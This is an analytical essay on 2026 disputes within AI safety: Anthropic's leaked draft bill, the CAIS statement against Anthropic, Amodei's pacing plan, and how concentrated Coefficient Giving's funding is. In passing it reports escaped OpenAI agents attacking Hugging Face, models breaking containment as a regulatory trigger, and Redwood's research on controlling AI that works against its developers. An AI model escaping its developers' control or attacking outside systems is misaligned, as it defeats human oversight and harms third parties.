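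Other readers found the talk politically lopsided. Ngo, who describes himself as right-wing, had presented concern about concentrated power as mainly Republican and cited Elon Musk as someone trying to prevent such concentration. David Mathers replied on the EA Forum that much of the left's criticism of technology companies is about concentrated power. LessWrong readers noted that Musk's chatbot Grok had at one point been given instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. Ngo, who in 2024 had advised everyone to discount stated motives, conceded that he should have separated what people say they want from what they actually want. He guessed that Musk's desire for power would outweigh his belief in decentralisation.

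By 2026, his criticism was harsher. In the 2024 post he described a tendency and declined to condemn it, but in *What just happened?* he argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic while calling it safety work. One of his examples is WebGPT, a project that taught a language model to browse the internet. Some researchers joined it on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and it became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo concludes that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that fails to hold them to account.

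He says he is confident that these people can't be trusted, but not that faster progress was bad for the world. These claims are hard to separate. Commenters on *What just happened?* pointed out that whether researchers achieved the opposite of what they intended depends on what would have happened without them. If other companies would have built the same systems a year later with less care, the researchers may have done roughly what they set out to do.

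*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a 2026 reply, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. It blames the field's failures on political naivety and argues that better norms among researchers will not help a legislator who needs an enforceable rule. It therefore recommends separate political and financial arms that deal with power as it is. A commenter on *What just happened?* accepted that the field had sped up AI, but expected many readers to think Anthropic's existence good for the world. On this view, Anthropic would probably support a pause and has done more high-quality alignment research than the company that would otherwise have taken its place.

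## The 2026 split among safety advocates over Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, safety advocates fought openly over whether Anthropic's existence is good for the world. In October they attacked a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. In November the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Ngo had proposed judging whether groups share a power base by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they have in common. This dispute gives some evidence on both.

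### The bill that Politico published

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would make developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would periodically assess companies and models. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

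The department could not then shut the model down itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

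Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, the bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that had already divided advocates that summer. Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's version much weaker in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The FRONTIER Act sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before 2008, when banks that issued mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and easily found agencies that gave generous ratings.

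The court procedure drew the angriest criticism. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, but would have to consider how a block would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so Hashim argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law.

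Hashim's other objection was that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, might arrive the next year. It is odd to propose rules that only Congress can update while thinking AI might advance that quickly.

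The critics disagreed about how bad the draft was. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad", while Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered. Bullock thought the draft handled auditors' access to information better than the FRONTIER Act did. He also suggested that its weakest parts could be defended because rulemaking and emergency shutdown are the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse.

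Anthropic had reason to worry about that. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*. Mowshowitz concluded that the company feared a government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than a government unable to enforce them against everyone. The court procedure fits both that explanation and a sincere concern about abuse of executive power, so it is weak evidence of motive. The missing standards for evaluators are harder to excuse, because Congress could write them into the law itself without giving a president any discretion to abuse.

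### What Anthropic agreed to rewrite

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered within days. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his reply at length. Cimino said that the draft was a translation of policy ideas Anthropic had advocated for months, that it had been shared with a few congressional offices, and that it left out some things the company would like to see in law.

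He made his firmest promise about state laws, conceding that the wording was "not precise enough" and saying a new version would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company is able to shut down its model. He was less definite about the other complaints. He defended a meaningful burden of proof in court but said it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He noted that the damage thresholds came from California law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said Anthropic was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

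Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He argued that companies circulate the bill they are asking for, so the draft showed what compromise Anthropic would accept. He also complained that the summer's attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents would not have met the thresholds, so it "would not trigger anything". His complaint seems right about blocking a model but wrong about reporting, since Cimino said developers would have to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz welcomed another change, which would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release.

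The October draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June policy framework. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. The draft gave that decision to a judge. Anthropic had also said in June that, "absent a strong federal law", states should keep full authority to legislate. Yeni Şafak says the draft contradicts this, but that is true only if the proposed federal law is weak, and the critics and Anthropic disagreed about whether it was.

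### The statement of 18 November

CAIS released the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI after warning that such systems could escape human control and concentrate power. They say the company uses its safety branding to attract investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". According to the introduction, Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

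Constantin (2026) lists CAIS's three grounds in *'Not a safe AI company'*. One is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as an advantage. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* traces this charge to the company's filing for its share offering, which describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next. In September, Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. People still direct the work, so this is not yet full recursive self-improvement, but the filing supports the charge that Anthropic is promoting progress towards it to investors.

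The second ground is also well supported. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risk as its models improve. The company removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate.

The third ground, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills in California and New York, is more contested. According to The Decoder, Anthropic publicly backed transparency laws in both states and in Illinois. It also broke with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators, The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This record doesn't disprove the charge, because a company can ask for a softer bill and then endorse the result, but it does suggest that Anthropic wanted milder regulation rather than none.

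By late November more than 1,000 people had signed. The website displays 92 names, and by my count roughly a quarter belong to people who work for AI safety organisations or are known mainly for safety research. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI; and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution. The heads of PauseAI's global and American organisations both signed, a couple of months after their bitter separation.

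Most of the other signatories are from outside the field, including Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, several novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. They also include Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on AI ethics; Émile Torres, a persistent critic of effective altruism and longtermism; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". In 2024 he had disagreed with Ngo, arguing that people interested in AI safety were too diverse to count as a community. This coalition is much more diverse than that group.

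Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly. The closest thing to a reply is an essay its chief executive published 12 days later.

### Amodei's November plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the strategy that the signers condemn. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes other companies to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

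He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. That promise is much looser than the one the company dropped in February, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe rather than on whether particular safeguards exist.

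Continuing an argument he had begun in September, Amodei proposes to slow development without stopping it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises his five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally, as well as before releasing them.
- Independent testing would be mandatory, and the government could block unsafe models.
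- Outside evaluators would work within the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Amodei's plan is stronger than the October draft. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and the government could block training as well as deployment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should "primarily be a floor", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points, six weeks after calling the company's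 draft unacceptable.

The critics probably deserve some credit for this change, since Cimino's concession on state laws came straight after their complaints. But Cimino also said in October that Anthropic was already working on the September ideas about pacing and on new requirements for evaluators, so some of the November plan might have appeared anyway. The plan was also an essay, which is easier to write than a bill, and Anthropic had yet to show that it would ask Congress for everything in it.

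InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and planned to test a 14-day wait before using a new model in research on its successors. This wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. Mowshowitz also says that the AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised.

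### Who wants what

People who want a ban on superintelligence thought the plan was insufficient. Representative Greg Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and pointed to a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced. Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development.

Safety researchers who stay at Anthropic are harder to assign to a side, because they share much of the critics' alarm. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed the danger was real, as TheWrap reported in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said the company was trying its best but had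 no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he stays because he hopes his work will make extinction less likely. Yoshua Bengio, however, told Transformer in an October interview that people who prioritise safety should leave frontier AI companies.

The table adds the two rival bills to these positions. "Licensing" covers both permission for models and licences for the people who test them, because the October dispute was largely about the testers. A dash means the position is unclear from the public statements described here.

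| Position | General pause | Licensing | Outside testing | Federal override of state laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's November plan | Rejects it | Licensed testers; government may block models | Mandatory, with evaluators inside companies | Mostly against; federal law as a minimum |
| Anthropic's October draft | Not proposed | Evaluators register but need no licence | Mandatory | For, on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
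| FRONTIER Act | Not proposed | Licensed evaluators | Mandatory | For, on state laws about frontier AI |
| Center for AI Safety | No call for one, but faults Anthropic for dropping its own pledge | – | For (see below) | – |
| PauseAI | Demands it | – | – | – |
| Hubinger and Marks | Marks reports a wish to slow down | – | – | – |
| Casar and Sanders | For, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | – | – | – |

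CAIS's entry on testing comes from 2024, when its lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. The November statement contains no policy demands.

The table gives some support to the idea of a coalition. Everyone with a clear position on outside testing wants it mandatory, and the October quarrel was about how to license evaluators and what should follow from their findings. Most of these people also fear superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Hubinger names it as his main worry, CAIS condemns Anthropic for pursuing it, and Amodei wants a speed limit on it.

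But a shared demand identifies a coalition only if people outside the coalition don't make the same demand. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Support for outside scrutiny therefore isn't enough to place someone in the AI safety community, because the Trump administration would then belong to it too. Setting a federal minimum and overriding state laws are also quite different goals, and Anthropic moved from one towards the other within weeks.

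The disagreement over a pause looks more fundamental. PauseAI wants frontier development to stop, while Amodei wants it to continue more slowly, with Anthropic preferably in the lead. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all the relevant countries and companies joined it. If Amodei would, he and PauseAI differ mainly about what diplomacy can achieve, but if not, they have different goals.

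### Factions of one movement, or separate movements

By November 2026 the fighting was harsher than anything Ngo had heard of within AI safety in 2024. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) timed its campaign for the eve of Anthropic's share offering. Six days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic and four other companies over the danger of losing control of AI, according to CAIS's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The founder of one plaintiff, Irreplaceable, and a co-founder of another, Heat Initiative, signed the statement. Another plaintiff, Public Citizen, is a consumer group, so the lawsuit is not purely a dispute within AI safety.

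But factions of a single movement also fight. Britain's suffragists publicly condemned the suffragettes for smashing windows, though both wanted votes for women. People on the effective altruism forum had also attacked Anthropic before. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes one post that called the company's governance weak and influenced by investors, and accused it of hiding non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. Such criticism looks like an argument among people who feel entitled to hold Anthropic to their shared principles. The suffrage comparison is imperfect, though, because the suffragists and suffragettes wanted the same law, while PauseAI and Amodei do not.

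CAIS's own newsletter also suggests that only a minority took part in the November rebellion. It says that safety organisations had criticised Anthropic relatively little, and attributes this to "deep ties" and a belief that Anthropic is the most responsible developer. It adds that Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the field's sole funder, so critics fear for their grants and careers. The funding claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that Coefficient Giving is the dominant funder and gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna. The claim might become truer as Anthropic's founders, who have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, start giving it away.

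None of the 92 people shown on the website lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or at METR, Redwood Research or Apollo Research. Fear of losing money could explain this, but so could disagreement with the text. Another possible reason, in METR's case, is that it needs Anthropic's cooperation to assess Anthropic's models. CAIS also may not have asked everyone.

The signers include the leaders of CAIS, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and both PauseAI organisations, which is enough to show a serious split within AI safety. The accelerationists and other outsiders who signed aren't evidence of that split, because they were never part of AI safety. The split is not entirely new, since Ngo had already put MIRI, PauseAI and Anthropic in separate clusters. The signers also don't form a rival coalition with its own programme. Verdon, who wants AI to advance as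 fast as possible, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who wants it to stop, could sign the same text because it doesn't ask for any particular law.

Habryka remarked that he tended to gain power as his opponents did, which suggests another way to draw the boundary. The share offering raised more than $81 billion despite the statement. Safety groups that hope for grants from Anthropic's founders, or jobs at the company, stand to benefit from the offering, but PauseAI probably does not.

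## One dominant funder: what Coefficient Giving's money shows

Most philanthropic money for AI safety still passes through Coefficient Giving, though Anthropic's founders may one day be the field's largest donors. Most of the money Coefficient directs to the field comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give it through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient's staff investigate projects and recommend grants, which Good Ventures can refuse to fund.

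### Who pays for safety work

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It forecast more than $1 billion for 2026 in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026), and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Across all causes, including global health and farm animals, it directed over $1 billion in 2025 (Alexander Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026) and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026). On these figures, AI safety's share of its giving would rise from about a third in 2025 to about half in 2026.

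*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, compares Coefficient with other philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, and its 2026 figures are forecasts.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
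| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| All others listed | $29 million | $50 million |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because the bulletin includes policy grants. The Longview figure may be too high for AI safety alone, since Longview also works on other catastrophic risks. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports a total of over $50 million for more than 50 projects across all these risks.

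The table leaves out governments and the Future of Life Institute, which in 2021 received cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a £27 million fund for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The frontier labs and several philanthropies also set up a joint fund for outside researchers, but it is worth only a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

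The largest unknown is how much the labs spend on their own safety staff. Glass.ai counted 373 safety employees at four companies. If each costs $1 million a year in pay and computing power, which is a guess, the four companies together spend about $370 million a year, close to Coefficient's total for 2025. Coefficient clearly dominates philanthropic funding of AI safety, but it may not pay for most safety research.

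### About two funders' worth of independence

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. The same method works for funders. Suppose that four of them provide 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of a field's money:

$$0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.42 \qquad \frac{1}{0.42} \approx 2.4$$

The second calculation divides 1 by the sum to get an equivalent number of equal-sized funders. Five equal funders, for example, would each have a share of 0.2. The squares of their shares would add up to 0.2, and 1 divided by 0.2 is 5. The invented field has four funders but is as concentrated as a field with 2.4 equal ones.

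In the bulletin's figures for 2025, Coefficient provides 72% of the money. The squares of the funders' shares add up to 0.54, the same concentration as if about 1.8 funders gave equal amounts. Using Coefficient's own lower figure raises that number to about 2.0. If the 2026 forecasts are right, Coefficient's share will fall to 56% even though its spending will more than double, and the equivalent number of equal-sized funders will rise to about 2.6.

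This calculation assumes that the funders are independent, but they aren't entirely. According to the bulletin, some money appears in more than one row because funders also give to one another. Donors may also take advice from the same people. In an older call for AI governance proposals, Open Philanthropy offered to pass applications to other philanthropists it advised, and noted that each gave "far less" to the subject than it did. Someone Coefficient turned down could apply to another donor, but that donor may have heard Coefficient's opinion.

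### How much one nonprofit can depend on it

This money has funded the growth of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are working against their developers. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.42 million in 2021, when it was new, and another $10.7 million over 18 months in 2022. A $36 million grant followed in November 2025, more than SFF gave to all its grantees that year. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended over $70 million more for the next two years, or about $35 million a year, compared with about $7 million a year under the 2022 grant.

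Berger told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He was defending his own organisation's record, but it is hard to think of a customer that would have paid for Redwood's early research. However, his claim is about philanthropy in general, and another donor might have supported Redwood if Open Philanthropy had not, probably with less money.

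Other nonprofits have spread their risk across several funders. FAR.AI, which commissioned the interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its principal supporters included Coefficient, SFF and the science foundation Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). How well this protects FAR.AI against losing one of them depends on how much each gave.

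### Steering a field without giving orders

A funder with more than half the money can influence what researchers do without telling anyone what to conclude. One way is to publish a list of topics. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for research areas the funder had chosen with its technical advisers. A graduate student with two good ideas, only one of which is on the list, will probably apply with that one. A few years later, there would be more papers on the listed topic, more people qualified to supervise work on it, and a stronger case for putting it on the next list.

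Most of Coefficient's grants come from its own research rather than applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, so it helps to be someone its staff already know. In September 2026 it began recruiting founders for new safety organisations, offering up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, Astral Codex Ten reported. Coefficient says its grant-makers encourage existing grantees to bring them bigger plans, including larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity with help from a $68 million grant renewal. Higher salaries at favoured groups make it harder for other groups to hire.

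Relatively few people make Coefficient Giving's funding choices. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient made this change because it thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The speed helps applicants but leaves less time for a colleague to object.

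Funding for training takes longer to have an effect. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* lists a grant of $23.6 million over two years to the training programme MATS, though the entry failed the site's source check. Such a programme picks mentors, who pick students and topics. Coefficient's money has also paid for policy fellows in congressional offices. Berger told Smith that technical experts at philanthropically funded groups are the kind of people regulators could later hire.

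Applicants' expectations about what a funder will like are harder to observe, because nobody records the proposals that people never write. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises a podcast in which Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. From then on, Habryka said, Open Philanthropy's staff would hesitate to recommend a project unless it *obviously* posed little reputational risk. If that is right, an unusual project could lose out without anyone at Good Ventures having considered it. Habryka had lost funding himself, so he was well placed to notice such a change but also had a reason to resent it.

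Smaller funders partly offset Coefficient's influence. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, off-switches, liability laws and committees with veto powers, so groups that want to restrict AI can apply elsewhere. But SFF gave less than a tenth as much as Coefficient in 2025, and it has less time to investigate applicants. Mowshowitz, who has helped to choose its grants three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that there was no way to look seriously at every promising application. He gave low priority to training programmes because he expected others to fund them. A dominant funder can therefore influence even people who disagree with it, because they look for work it hasn't funded.

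Mowshowitz also thinks that applying for money damages the work, because people who must keep justifying themselves choose projects that are easy to explain to a stranger. Ten equal funders would create the same pressure, but applicants turned down by one could try the others.

None of this shows how far Coefficient has changed the field's research. A good test would be to compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed out, and check whether the two groups were working on different subjects three years later. Knowing whether the unsuccessful applicants had left the field would be especially informative.

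Coefficient thinks the concentration of funding is a problem. In October 2025, it urged other philanthropists to enter the field in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, asking them to "correct our blind spots and make new bets" (quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Open Philanthropy also awarded a prize to an essay that disputed short timelines, which is some evidence that it doesn't fund only work it agrees with.

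### The money that stopped reaching Lightcone

Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone $4.5 million over two years for work that included running the LessWrong forum, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*. In 2023 it gave another $2.96 million, but *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* describes $370,000 of this as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's work other than LessWrong and new projects.

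In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, including rationalist community building, that together made up less than 5% of its annual grants. The exclusion covered whole organisations, so Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend grants to Lightcone, even for unrelated work. Good Ventures apparently made the change because Moskovitz did not believe in the work and thought it harmed his reputation. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected groups for the surprise.

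The episode shows that the donor's power is separate from the adviser's. Open Philanthropy's staff might have thought a Lightcone project excellent and still been unable to recommend it. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* argued that the phrase "Open Philanthropy funds X" had therefore become misleading, and that groups planning their budgets needed to know what Good Ventures would pay for. The donor couple's preferences and the professional staff's judgement therefore both affect which safety groups can grow.

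The Lightcone case also shows the limits of Coefficient Giving's power. LessWrong, which Lightcone runs, is still online, and safety researchers still argue about grant-making there. Tallinn and smaller donors kept funding Lightcone. Losing Coefficient Giving's money probably slowed Lightcone's growth more than it threatened its survival, though a group with less loyal readers might have closed.

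The exclusion is stronger evidence of division than most of what Habryka told Ngo in 2024, because it involved withholding money. The field's main funder refused to support the organisation behind the field's best-known forum. But people in the two camps can still fund the same programme, even if they dislike each other's organisations. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a grant-making programme expected to give away $20 million that year, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were among its first funders.

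### Gebru's charge and the distraction argument

Some critics object to the kind of research this money buys. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, did so in Wired in November 2022, in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. Gebru argued that billionaires attracted to effective altruism and longtermism had financed both the fear of a hostile superintelligence and the companies trying to build a friendly one. Gebru said this had led to a race to build ever larger general-purpose models, which already reproduce bias and depend on exploited, low-paid workers while their makers promise a wonderful future. Gebru preferred small systems built for a particular community, such as speech tools made by a Māori broadcaster for its own language.

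Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The OpenAI grant also came with a board seat for Karnofsky. It is unclear whether this money changed the outcome. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, over 30 times the foundation's grant, and could see a commercial opportunity without longtermism. The early money might have mattered more for reputation, since it helped OpenAI recruit people who cared about safety.

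A related objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that people are already suffering. Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that critics have made this argument mostly in the popular media. They reconstruct it as a philosophical argument so that readers can assess each premise. It rests on the empirical premise that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, and on the value judgement that the attention lost was worth more than the attention gained. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility could accept the empirical premise but reject the value judgement.

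Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the empirical premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 participants headlines about catastrophe, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence about the public, at least in the short run. It may not apply to legislators, who can hold only so many hearings, or to students, who can write only one dissertation, because they have to choose between topics and headline readers don't.

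Money is limited too, so Gebru's argument is stronger there, but it depends on where these donors would otherwise have spent their money. Moskovitz and Tuna's other large causes are global health and farm animals, so money not spent on AI safety would probably have gone to something like malaria medicine rather than research on facial recognition. Ethics research also hadn't disappeared from the conferences that Roytburg and Miller mapped, although their choice of conferences favoured ethics. Talent may be a better example of distraction than money, because a student who cares about AI has a strong reason to choose a well-paid safety fellowship over an unfunded ethics project.

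The political theorist Rob Reich has a broader objection that would apply even if every grant were wise. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 conversation with Berger, Reich described big philanthropy as the use of private assets for public influence and said it deserves scrutiny like any other power in a democracy. He asked why donors should also get tax subsidies and limited accountability for pursuing their own idea of the good. He suggested that philanthropists could earn legitimacy by paying for long experiments and then asking elected governments to adopt the ones that work.

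Berger replied that large gifts differ from small ones only in degree, and that people should be free to act on their own moral views. He also pointed out that elections leave out some interests, such as those of children abroad who need a malaria vaccine but can't vote in America. This argument is a good defence of paying for vaccines but works less well for AI policy, because most of the people an American AI law would govern can vote. The argument would still apply to foreigners and future generations.

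### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed some of its critics to find out who was funding them. Elon Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional company, and OpenAI suspected him of secretly supporting other opponents of the plan. NBC News reported that October that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, including the advocacy group Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog that criticises AI companies.

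Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home during dinner. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted to know about Musk's involvement but also demanded private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had co-sponsored. He accused the company of using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that this raised fair questions about its funding and possible coordination.

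Encode and the Midas Project both said that Musk did not fund them, and OpenAI published no evidence that he did. The Future of Life Institute had the clearest tie to Musk, who gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015, but a ten-year-old gift is weak evidence of who organised a campaign in 2025. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

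Asking who funds an advocacy group is reasonable, and a secret payment from a competitor would breach ordinary disclosure standards. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for a group's correspondence about a state law. Answering such demands takes lawyers, which a small nonprofit may not be able to afford. OpenAI was also looking for a hidden funder, although the field's dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, publishes most of its grants in a database.

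### What the stock listings change

Anthropic's listing could lead to donations far larger than Coefficient's. In March 2026 Transformer estimated the founders' pledged donations at $37.8 billion. By the offering in November, they were worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

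Nobody knows how quickly the money will arrive. If the founders gave away 10% of the $112 billion each year, that would be about $11 billion a year. Reich notes that rich people have tended to give closer to 1% to 1.5%, which would be at most $1.7 billion. Much of it will go to causes other than AI, and donors can leave it for years in donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but don't require any payouts. Even so, a modest share of the higher figure would exceed everything in the bulletin's table.

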